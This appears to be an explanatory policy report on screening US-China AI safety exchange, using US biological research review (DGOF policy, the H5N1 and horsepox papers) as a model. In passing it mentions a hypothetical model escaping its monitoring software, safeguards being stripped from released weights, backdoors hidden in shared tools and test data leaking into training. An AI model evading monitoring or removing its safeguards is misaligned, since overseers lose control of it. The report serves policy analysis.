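# Biological Research Review, Nuclear Classification and Deemed-Export Rules as Models for Screening AI Safety Exchange

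## What AI safety exchange involves and how three US regimes screen science

AI safety exchange means scientists from different countries sharing research, data, code, test methods or incident reports about making AI safe. Much of it is ordinary academic work, such as writing a paper with co-authors in Boston and Beijing, sharing testing software or visiting another laboratory for a week. It concerns governments when the countries are rivals, because research that helps one side control its AI systems may also help the other side build stronger ones.

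The United States has faced versions of this problem in biology, nuclear physics and commercial technology with military uses. For each, it built a screening regime, a standing set of rules, reviewers and penalties through which officials decide, before release, what knowledge scientists may share. AI safety research has no such regime of its own, though export controls cover some of what AI researchers might want to send abroad.

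### Contact between the United States and China

Scientists began cooperating on AI well before their governments did. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those from any other two countries. China overtook Britain as American researchers' largest foreign partner in 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

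After a larger conference in Singapore in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part alongside staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University. The *Singapore Consensus* holds that sharing much of what safety research finds "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and much of the argument over screening is about how large that exception is.

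Official contact is thinner. The two governments held one dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Former US officials whom Chow (2026) quotes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* favour such talks partly for what Washington can learn about China's advances and weaknesses. (Beijing can presumably learn the same sort of thing about the United States.)

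During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's short official notice, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), gave November as the date of the next round. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

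The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a plain example of AI safety exchange. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not cover test methods. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation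 on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). As of early December, public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue held its November round. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What changes hands

Sharing safety research can mean anything from emailing a paper to handing over a working AI system. A major consideration for whoever has to approve the exchange is whether the sender could take back what was shared.

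| Material | What the recipient gets | Can the sender recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods and results, in words and equations | No |
| Code | Working programs, such as software for running tests | No, though the sender can stop supplying updates |
| Test sets | Questions or tasks that measure how a model behaves, often with the answers | No |
| Incident reports | An account of what a model did wrong, how people noticed and what they changed | No, though a flaw is worth less to an attacker after its repair |
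| Model access | Permission to query a model that stays on its owner's computers | Yes, for future queries; the recipient keeps the answers already given |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained AI model | No |
| Conversation during visits | Know-how, including which attempts failed | No, and often there is no record of it |

Model access is the only form of exchange that the sender can later cut off. Sharing weights gives up the most control, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without needing anything more from its maker. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model's risks spread across borders irreversibly once its developer releases the weights, and that users can remove the safeguards with relative ease.

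If a test set's questions end up in a model's training data, the model's score rises without the model becoming any safer or more capable, and the test stops measuring what its makers designed it to measure. This can happen without bad intent. One partial solution is to run the test on the model in a closed environment, so that the other party sees the result but not the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such arrangements can keep test data private.

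Conversation is probably the hardest of the seven to screen, because a reviewer has no document to read beforehand. When a visiting scientist asks why an experiment failed, the host has to decide right away whether to answer.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover occurs when safety research makes the recipient's AI systems more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

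After its first round of training, a language model is good at continuing text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. If the raters mark down insults and instructions for making poisons, the adjusted model produces fewer of them, which is the safety benefit. Raters also mark down answers that are wrong, rambling or off topic, so the same procedure reduces those too.

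The second effect was large. When OpenAI applied RLHF to its GPT-3 models in 2022, its raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original model with 175 billion. A laboratory given RLHF purely as a safety technique would also have acquired much of what turned language models into useful products.

Spillover varies enormously between kinds of safety work, so this example does not represent all of them. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used in training, for instance, probably adds nothing to what a model can do. A gain also counts as spillover only if the recipient would not have had it anyway. OpenAI published its account of RLHF for anyone to read, so an official who stopped an American from explaining it to a Chinese colleague the following year would have prevented very little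 spillover.

### Four risks of cooperation

Spillover accounts for two of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify in cooperation on AI safety between rivals.

Cooperation could advance the global frontier, meaning the most that any AI system anywhere can do. A state that hoped to be the only one with some capability would object to this. So would anyone who thinks the capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, but that objection applies even to research done with no foreigners involved, so screening recipients by nationality does not address it.

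Cooperation could also help a state's rival more than the state itself. This mainly worries whichever state is ahead, or believes it is. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from testing. To find out how much harm a model can do, testers need techniques for drawing out its best performance. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which markedly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A tester who shares a new technique of this kind may also be helping the rival improve its models.

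AI safety exchange can also involve sensitive information that has little to do with AI itself. Suppose researchers in two countries want to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a power grid. A serious estimate requires detailed knowledge of the grid, including its weak points, which few governments would give a rival. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon raise the same problem, because writing good questions requires knowing the answers.

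Finally, a hostile partner could exploit cooperation by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or by diverting computing power lent for safety experiments to other uses. Building shared tools in public and rewarding outsiders who find flaws lowers the chance that a backdoor goes unnoticed, but it does not prevent misuse of lent computing power.

Bucknall and colleagues derived this list from theories of how states cooperate and compete. They do not claim it is complete, and they attach no probabilities to it, so an official can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how often she will find it. They also chose not to study the benefits of cooperation in each area, which any actual decision would have to weigh. Universities already tell researchers to check partners against sanctions lists and to consult the Commerce Control List, the US government's catalogue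 of items under export control, but Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these tools address the specifics of a given technology.

### Three questions for deciding what to share

Reviewers of biological research first consider what an experiment could produce. A virologist studying which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals may have an entirely protective purpose and blameless colleagues, but the reviewer still has to consider the virus the experiment could create and the written instructions for making it. From 2012 until July 2026, US policy used the category of dual-use research of concern, meaning life sciences research whose results people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A July 2026 policy introduced the category of dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and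 could seriously harm society.

Nuclear classification depends on what the information is about. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government declassifies it. By the statute's terms, a weapon design worked out by a physicist with no government job is secret even if no official has marked it as classified.

Under deemed-export rules, the need for a licence depends on the item and on who will receive it. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law deems this an export to China. The engineer may need a Commerce Department licence to show that colleague the file, but not to show it to an American. The fundamental research exclusion exempts research intended for open publication from most export control, and much university science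 depends on this exclusion.

### Two ways to be wrong

A screening regime can release something it should have withheld (wrongful release) or withhold something it should have released (wrongful withholding). An AI laboratory commits the first error if it sends a rival a "safety" tool that mainly makes the rival's models stronger. Officials commit the second if they block a report on how a model escaped its monitoring software, and a laboratory abroad then makes the same mistake with a more powerful model.

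For a given quality of judgement, stricter rules lead reviewers to release fewer harmful items but withhold more harmless ones. How strict the rules should be depends on how much is lost through each kind of error. Let $p$ be the probability that releasing an item would do serious harm, $H$ the loss from that harm, and $B$ the benefit lost by withholding a harmless item. Release has the lower expected loss when $pH < (1-p)B$, or $p < B/(B+H)$. If a wrongful release does nine times as much harm as a wrongful withholding, a reviewer should approve only items for which she puts the chance of serious harm below 10 percent. Reviewers seldom have numbers like these, but they still make the comparison implicitly.

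Officials have reason to be cautious because they can release withheld material later but cannot recall it once it is released. The strength of that reason depends on how quickly the material loses value. A paper on the theory of testing may lose little by waiting a year, while a warning about a fault in systems already in use may lose nearly all its value in a month.

One error is also easier to detect than the other. Investigators can sometimes trace a leaked design to the person who approved its release, but hardly anyone can identify an accident that a withheld method would have prevented. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has good reason to refuse release.

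## How biological research review decides

The US government has rewritten its test for dangerous biology experiments every few years since 2012. The early versions relied on lists that a researcher could check quickly, but the July 2026 version relies much more on judgement. It also bars federal money for some work because of where the foreign partners are and who employs them, regardless of the experiment.

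### From a list of agents to a judgement of risk

The idea goes back to a 2004 report in which the National Research Council recommended reviewing certain "experiments of concern". A federal advisory board then helped establish the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), as Gillum, Knight and Vogel recount in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025).

The 2012 policy for federal agencies and its 2014 companion for universities and other institutions used two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The other named seven effects an experiment might have, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it resist treatment. If a project matched both lists, reviewers judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. Projects that involved none of the 15 agents and toxins were exempt from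 this review.

This made the test quick and predictable, but it missed anything unlisted, including every coronavirus. The 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens instead defined the pathogens it covered by their properties. A proposal went to department-level reviewers if the work would probably create or use a pathogen that scientists had made more contagious or deadlier, and that could spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them gravely ill. Without a list to check, somebody had to predict what the experiment would produce.

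In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy merged the two approaches into one policy. Category 1 kept the DURC test with longer lists, and Category 2 covered the pandemic pathogens. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave institutions until May 6, 2025, to prepare.

The people who had to prepare for the policy found its text hard to use. Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers together in Reno in October 2024 and analysed two days of discussion. Participants complained that the policy left key terms undefined, and they expected universities to apply the same rules differently. Some said they did not know how to apply it. Because the organisers had invited participants through professional networks and the policy was not yet in force, the discussion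 shows how these specialists read the text but not how the policy would have worked.

On May 5, 2025, a day before the merged policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also introduced the term dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. According to the University of Maine's summary of a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of medical research, NIH followed the order by committing to end support for such work in countries of concern and to suspend the rest.

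The replacement took more than fourteen months. The White House science office approved it on July 20, 2026 and released it eight days later. It supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

That description is about half right. The list of agents has gone, and the policy can now reach any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that harms people, animals, plants or the environment. The list of seven effects has survived from 2012 with little change:

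- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it hardier, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

A match can now rule out government funding. Under the 2012 policy, it led to a review and usually to a plan for managing the risk. Under the 2026 policy, the government will not pay for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven effects if the result could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that only "could potentially result in" such an effect, with consequences on the same scale, counts as potential DGOF research, which the government may fund after an independent board has reviewed it.

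### How much the definitions leave open

The decision on a proposal therefore depends on a few words about likelihood. Under the U.S. Government policy, an outcome "has the potential" to occur if relevant experts would expect it to happen "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The policy gives no number for either phrase. A reviewer who takes "non-trivial" to mean one chance in a hundred will send many more projects to the board than one who takes it to mean one in ten, and both can claim to be following the text. The drafters did not define "substantial risk", although that phrase separates research the board may approve from research the government will not fund.

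The definition of harm is looser still. "Significant negative societal consequences" means an event with "a substantially negative outcome" for at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. This is nearly circular, since "substantially" adds little to "significant". The examples clarify it somewhat. They include a surge of hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. An "information hazard" can also count, so the danger may lie in what readers learn from a paper even if nothing escapes from a laboratory. The text explicitly treats creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, as making an agent more harmful.

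Setting separate thresholds for likelihood and harm, instead of multiplying the two, also creates a problem. An experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths, yet it would presumably fall outside the definition because most experts would call that pandemic highly unlikely. Reviewers could correct for this by treating smaller chances as "non-trivial" when the stakes are higher. The wording permits this but includes no instruction to do so.

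Under a footnote to the definition of the banned category, reviewers should weigh a project's possible harm against its benefit in helping to develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines. It is not clear whether a large enough benefit takes a project out of the banned category or only helps a borderline project.

Scientists noticed the looseness at once, including those who wanted tighter rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control of such work, thought the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. Both outcomes seem possible because the text specifies so little. The argument for writing it this way is that lists go out of date, and the 2012 list was no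 help with a pathogen nobody had thought to add. But with a list, most biologists could easily see that the rules did not apply to them, while under the 2026 policy every life scientist at a federally funded institution has to ask whether they do.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose Dr. Marsh, a virologist at a state university, studies a cattle virus. The vaccine farmers use against it works a little worse each year, and she wants federal money to find out why. Her work might produce a strain that the vaccine no longer stops, though she does not want to make the virus more dangerous. Her two foreign partners are a veterinary laboratory in Kenya, which would examine samples, and a computational biologist at an institute in Beijing, who would model the results.

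Before submitting anything, Marsh compares her plan with the definitions and attests to her conclusion in writing. She has to consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc.", so very few kinds of risk are excluded. She decides that a vaccine-resistant strain is a real possibility and that an outbreak among cattle could do serious economic damage, so she declares the project as potential DGOF research.

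Her university then does its own review. It must have an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough life sciences expertise to judge such work and no conflict of interest over the project. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of their biosafety committees. The review entity and Marsh write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official, the institutional contact for DGOF research, certifies under penalty of law that the application is accurate.

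Marsh and the committee prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan only if the funding agency is seriously considering the proposal. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, and it must list safeguards, which may include stronger cybersecurity, limits on who enters the laboratory and advance notice to journals.

Marsh cuts one line of work and moves another to a less dangerous relative of the virus. This kind of substitution has a scientific drawback. Gillum and colleagues describe a long dispute in which some researchers recommend safer surrogates, while virologists reply that surrogates often don't behave like the real pathogen.

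The text is also inconsistent about the purpose of such a plan. According to the definitions section, it is not a plan for "the performance of DGOF or potential DGOF research", but elsewhere the policy permits potential DGOF research after review. The most sensible reading is probably that the changes should remove enough risk for the board to be confident that the work will not become DGOF research, but a cautious university lawyer could read it more strictly.

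The funding agency checks Marsh's attestation and passes the file to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole government. The agency also checks proposals whose applicants declared no risk, and can flag a project that the scientist and university missed. The board is only partly third-party, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it beside outside experts. Its members must cover fields from molecular biology and clinical medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies also get a chance to contribute information.

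The board has 90 calendar days from receiving the material to make a recommendation, "to the extent practicable". It can ask Marsh for more information, and the policy does not specify whether the time she takes to answer counts toward the 90 days. If the virus had already caused a declared agricultural emergency, and her work were necessary for an effective response, the head of the agency could request an expedited review after consulting the White House science adviser and the national security adviser. The board would then aim to finish within 30 days. Work critical to national security can also qualify for expedited review. In either case, the agency has to think that the potential benefits exceed the risks before it makes the request.

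Suppose the board recommends approval and the agency, which makes the final decision, awards the grant. The university committee then checks at least once a year that Marsh is following the plan. If the risk rises, she should halt the research and notify the committee, the institutional contact and the agency. If the work ever looks like actual DGOF research, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

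Marsh could have avoided most of this by attesting at the start that her project carried no such risk, but the chance of being caught and punished might have deterred her. The agency might have noticed the omission, and the board may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. For a false attestation, both the scientist and the university can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. New grant terms are also to make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages for fraud.

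The audit is weaker than the 25 percent figure suggests, because that is a maximum and there is no minimum. NIH alone receives tens of thousands of grant applications a year, so auditing close to a quarter of them would be an enormous job for one board. The penalties, however, may make researchers too cautious. A scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise unanticipated DGOF research, as well as for lying about it, and the definitions are vague, so a careful researcher has reason to declare too much or choose another topic.

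### Foreign partners

None of those steps would make Marsh's project eligible for federal funding while her Beijing partner was part of it. Federal agencies may not fund the policy's second category, international research of concern (IROC), which includes any life sciences research conducted in a country of concern, or conducted outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The ban applies regardless of what the experiment could produce, so a study of honeybee genetics with the same institute would also be ineligible.

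Research review had a narrower recipient test before 2026. Under the 2024 policy, NIH committed not to fund Category 1 or Category 2 research in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria or Venezuela. West and Bohn explained in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (2025) that this ban applied to those two categories, so the honeybee study would have passed. Under the 2026 policy, the recipient test no longer depends on whether the research content is dangerous.

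A review that judged content now also tests the recipient, and for a listed country that test alone decides the outcome. The government refuses to fund DGOF research anywhere because it considers the product too dangerous for anyone to make. The ban on entities of concern, however, is based on distrust of the partner, and its text has no provision for arguing that a particular project is harmless or would benefit both countries. An American official who applied this rule to AI safety exchange with China would never consider what the research contains.

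The wording leaves one gap, because it covers only work in a country of concern and work done abroad by listed people and institutions. If the Beijing modeller moved to Marsh's campus and worked only there, this funding ban would apparently not apply, although deemed-export rules might. Keeping him in Beijing without pay would not avoid the ban, because the policy counts anyone who contributes substantively to a project as key personnel, paid or not, and Marsh has to give the agency their names and affiliations.

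The Kenyan laboratory gets an individual assessment. The head of the funding agency has to ensure that the laboratory meets US biosafety and biosecurity standards, consulting the Secretary of State where appropriate. The policy calls for a "risk-based method" but does not supply one, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same laboratory.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that resulted from such work, if the agent would bring the proposal within the DGOF definitions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments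 where biology and AI overlap.

This exemption suits rules about physical organisms, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody builds it. It fits less well with the policy's mention of information hazards. It also means that software that designs new pathogens may be eligible for funding if everyone involved works in the United States, while a harmless statistical model shared with a listed institute is ineligible.

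### Publication and private money

If Marsh gets her results, the policy gives the government little new power over what she does with them. When a journal advises authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, she and her co-authors must describe the precautions they took, any limits the grant placed on information, and the status of the university's review. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for potential DGOF papers, and editors "could consider" reviewing them more strictly than usual, but neither step is required.

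A grant may also carry a mitigation plan that requires the researcher to notify a publisher before submission or to limit what she shares, and the agency can enforce those terms because it controls the money. Universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Still, the main decision comes before the experiment, when a refusal ends the project and leaves no dangerous result to contain. In AI safety exchange, the material often exists already, as when a laboratory is deciding whether to send abroad a report on an incident that has already happened.

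Federal funding also determines how far the policy reaches. A university that takes any federal life sciences funding must evaluate all its life sciences research against the definitions, including work that a foundation or company pays for. Each year, it must report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main federal funder. The ban applies only to federal funding, so the policy does not prohibit privately funded DGOF research at that university. For a company with no federal funding, the U.S. Government policy only "strongly encourages" equivalent procedures and warns that neglecting them may affect future eligibility for grants and contracts.

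The drafters acknowledge that stopping all American DGOF research would take new legislation, and an interagency group is to explore how to manage the privately funded part. The 2024 policy had the same gap for privately funded research, and participants in the Reno workshop feared it would push risky research towards less regulated places in the United States or abroad.

### What exists in December 2026

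Most of this procedure depends on guidance, lists and people that the agencies had to supply after July. The deadlines below run from July 20, the date on the policy.

| Task | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the independent review body | 90 days | October 18, 2026 |
| Officials publish the list of entities of concern | 120 days | November 17, 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance | 120 days in one section, 180 in another | November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027 |
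| Institutions set up review committees and name a contact | 180 days | January 16, 2027 |

The policy itself sets the two dates for guidance. Its opening section gives departments 180 days to issue implementation guidance, while a later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. These could be read as two separate documents. NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and the summary for biologists in Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) mention only the 120-day limit. Cobb counts from the policy's release on July 28, which would move the date to November 25.

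The shorter deadline has passed by either way of counting, and there is no public sign that NIH met it. Harvard Medical School, in a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still placed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. This does not prove that NIH missed the deadline, because November 16 was a day before the earlier possible date. Public notices also do not show whether the review body has members or whether officials have published the list of entities of concern.

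The delay matters most to scientists whose work NIH had already flagged as potential DGOF research under the 2025 order. Their projects stay paused until the agency's guidance and the review body both exist. Marsh would also have to wait, because her university must have its own procedures in place before it can send a potential DGOF proposal to the agency. The university has until mid-January to write them.

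## What biological research review has caught and missed

Public records describe only four projects that reached the strictest US review of pathogen research between 2017 and 2025, too few to work out an error rate. The best-documented decision dates from 2011 and 2012, when a government advisory board opposed the full publication of two bird flu papers and then changed its mind.

### The H5N1 papers

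H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people and often kills those it infects, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions that could spread through the air between mammals. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Its reviewers had assessed the proposals' scientific merit, but no federal policy yet required anyone to check them for possible misuse before the work began.

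That check began only after the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside scientists, for advice. By then the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta, and editors and referees had read the manuscripts. It was too late to stop the experiments, but the board could still limit how many more people learned the methods.

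In December the board unanimously advised the journals to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government meant to offer the full text to flu researchers and health officials with a good reason to see it, but nobody found a workable way to do so. Somebody would have had to choose readers in many countries and stop them from passing the text on. Export law was another obstacle, because a paper for selected readers might not qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. The senders could then have needed licences to share it with the countries where H5N1 was circulating. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that no system of restricted access could be ready in time for these two papers, and they preferred full publication after a delay.

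The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and the authors had clarified how dangerous their viruses were. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to get out of the dispute rather than to produce a balanced assessment. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

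The reversal does not show that the December advice was wrong, because the options had changed. In December members could recommend restricted access as a compromise, but by March they knew that nobody could carry it out. Some who voted to publish might still have preferred restricted access if it had been available.

It is also hard to say whether publication was a wrongful release. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed publications on this kind of research and interviewed eight experts. None of the publications identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from the research, although one expert was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Some publications credited the two H5N1 studies with identifying the kinds of mutation that could let the virus spread between people. Others argued that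 such work had not led directly to any vaccine or drug, and the experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce any. So more than a decade later, there is still no agreed figure for either the harm or the benefit.

Flu researchers acted faster than the government did. They voluntarily stopped this line of work in January 2012 and resumed a year later, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The federal government didn't issue rules for deciding whether to fund similar experiments until December 2017, after what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called six years of debate.

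The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export. European Union law requires a licence to send technology connected with certain dangerous pathogens outside the Union, and officials decided that this covered sending the paper to *Science* in Washington. Fouchier applied under protest, arguing that the law exempts basic research, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

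Erasmus went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government and read the exemptions for basic research and public information narrowly. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs an export licence to publish. Dutch officials had held a possible veto over research that the United States had helped pay for and an American board had already cleared. Any exchange of research between countries can run into this problem, since approval in one country does not bind the other.

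### What reached the reviewers

The 2017 framework moved the decision to before the experiment for the riskiest work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, set up a panel to review proposals to create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. HHS's public online list contains four projects.

| Year sent to the panel | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu might come to spread through the air | Funded, with changes |
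| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Funded, with changes |
| 2019 | Work at a network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not funded; the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not public; mainly enhanced-pathogen work | Not funded |

The first two had already been reviewed once. NIH had funded them in 2013, and in 2014 it identified them as two of 21 projects covered by a government-wide pause on certain work with influenza and two coronaviruses.

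According to the HHS list, the panel asked for changes to two projects and rejected the enhanced-pathogen part of the other two. This contradicts critics who have described the panel as a rubber stamp. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, wrote that it let almost everything proceed without modification. However, official accounts of the 2019 project differ. According to HHS, the panel found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reported that the panel had found the proposal acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. The dangerous part did not go ahead in either account, but it is unclear whether the panel stopped it.

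The number of projects that agencies have identified as dual-use research of concern is harder to find. In 2026 GAO reported that HHS agencies send information on these projects to the president's homeland security adviser but do not publish it regularly. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents and toxins. These needed a check under the 2012 policy, and an unknown fraction turned out to be research of concern.

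Journals have screened far more material and stopped very little of it. The American Society for Microbiology introduced special checks at its journals after the anthrax letters of 2001. In the early years, editors looked more closely at about 300 of some 14,000 manuscripts and sent two to the full publications board. Journal editors see the work at the same late stage as the advisory board did in 2011. They can remove a paragraph or reject a paper, but the authors keep their results and can submit them elsewhere.

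A more specific weakness of the panel's short list of cases is that its members could review only what a funding agency sent them. Agencies had to send proposals that were "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pandemic pathogens, but GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never set a standard for that phrase. One expert told GAO that some readers could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others to mean certain. If it meant certain, hardly any experiment would qualify, because scientists rarely know the result in advance.

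Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Those at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted that the wording left room for subjective judgement. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, yet NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had written guidance to help staff apply them. NIAID also told staff to include doubtful cases. The first three referrals all came from NIAID, which funds most of the relevant work.

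The auditors also could not judge whether the panel had the right expertise, because HHS kept its membership secret. Officials explained that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted the concern but thought HHS could publish the members' qualifications without their names. It also recommended a clear standard for "reasonably anticipated". HHS had carried out neither recommendation by December 2025, almost three years later.

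### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by scientists at the University of Alberta who had recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct, from synthetic DNA. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, a close relative that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Few people worried about horsepox itself. The researchers and the American company that paid for the work, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, were interested in it as the basis for a safer vaccine.

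US research review did not apply because the funding was private and the laboratory was in Canada. Even in the United States, the main federal rules that bind privately funded work cover the handling of certain listed agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

Federal funding would not necessarily have brought the horsepox work under federal review, though. Horsepox was not among the 15 agents and toxins on the 2012 list, and it was not a likely cause of a human pandemic, so the 2017 framework probably would not have covered it either. The danger lay in what readers could learn from the method about a different virus. A committee at *PLOS ONE* did consider the potential for misuse and approved publication.

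Under the 2026 policy, an American university with federal life sciences funding would have to evaluate a similar project. But a company could still pay a Canadian university without such funding to carry out the project.

### The projects paused in 2025

The same system has also stopped work that looks fairly safe. In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 projects under a May executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. In a letter to the White House, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 awards that might have to stop.

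Tuberculosis is an odd disease to top such a list. It kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists do not generally expect it to cause a sudden, uncontrollable epidemic. By Treatment Action Group's count, NIH had flagged twelve of the suspended tuberculosis awards under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. Researchers studying how the bacterium becomes resistant often use resistant strains or alter the genes involved. Such work can match the wording of the definition even when its purpose is to defeat resistance that already exists in patients.

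ASM (2025), the microbiologists' society, told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the orders had stopped experiments tuberculosis laboratories had performed safely for more than 40 years. Both groups represent people who do or depend on this research, so they have reason to emphasise its benefits. But some NIH staff had also judged part of it safe. According to Treatment Action Group, the *Washington Post* found that Memoli had overruled agency experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list.

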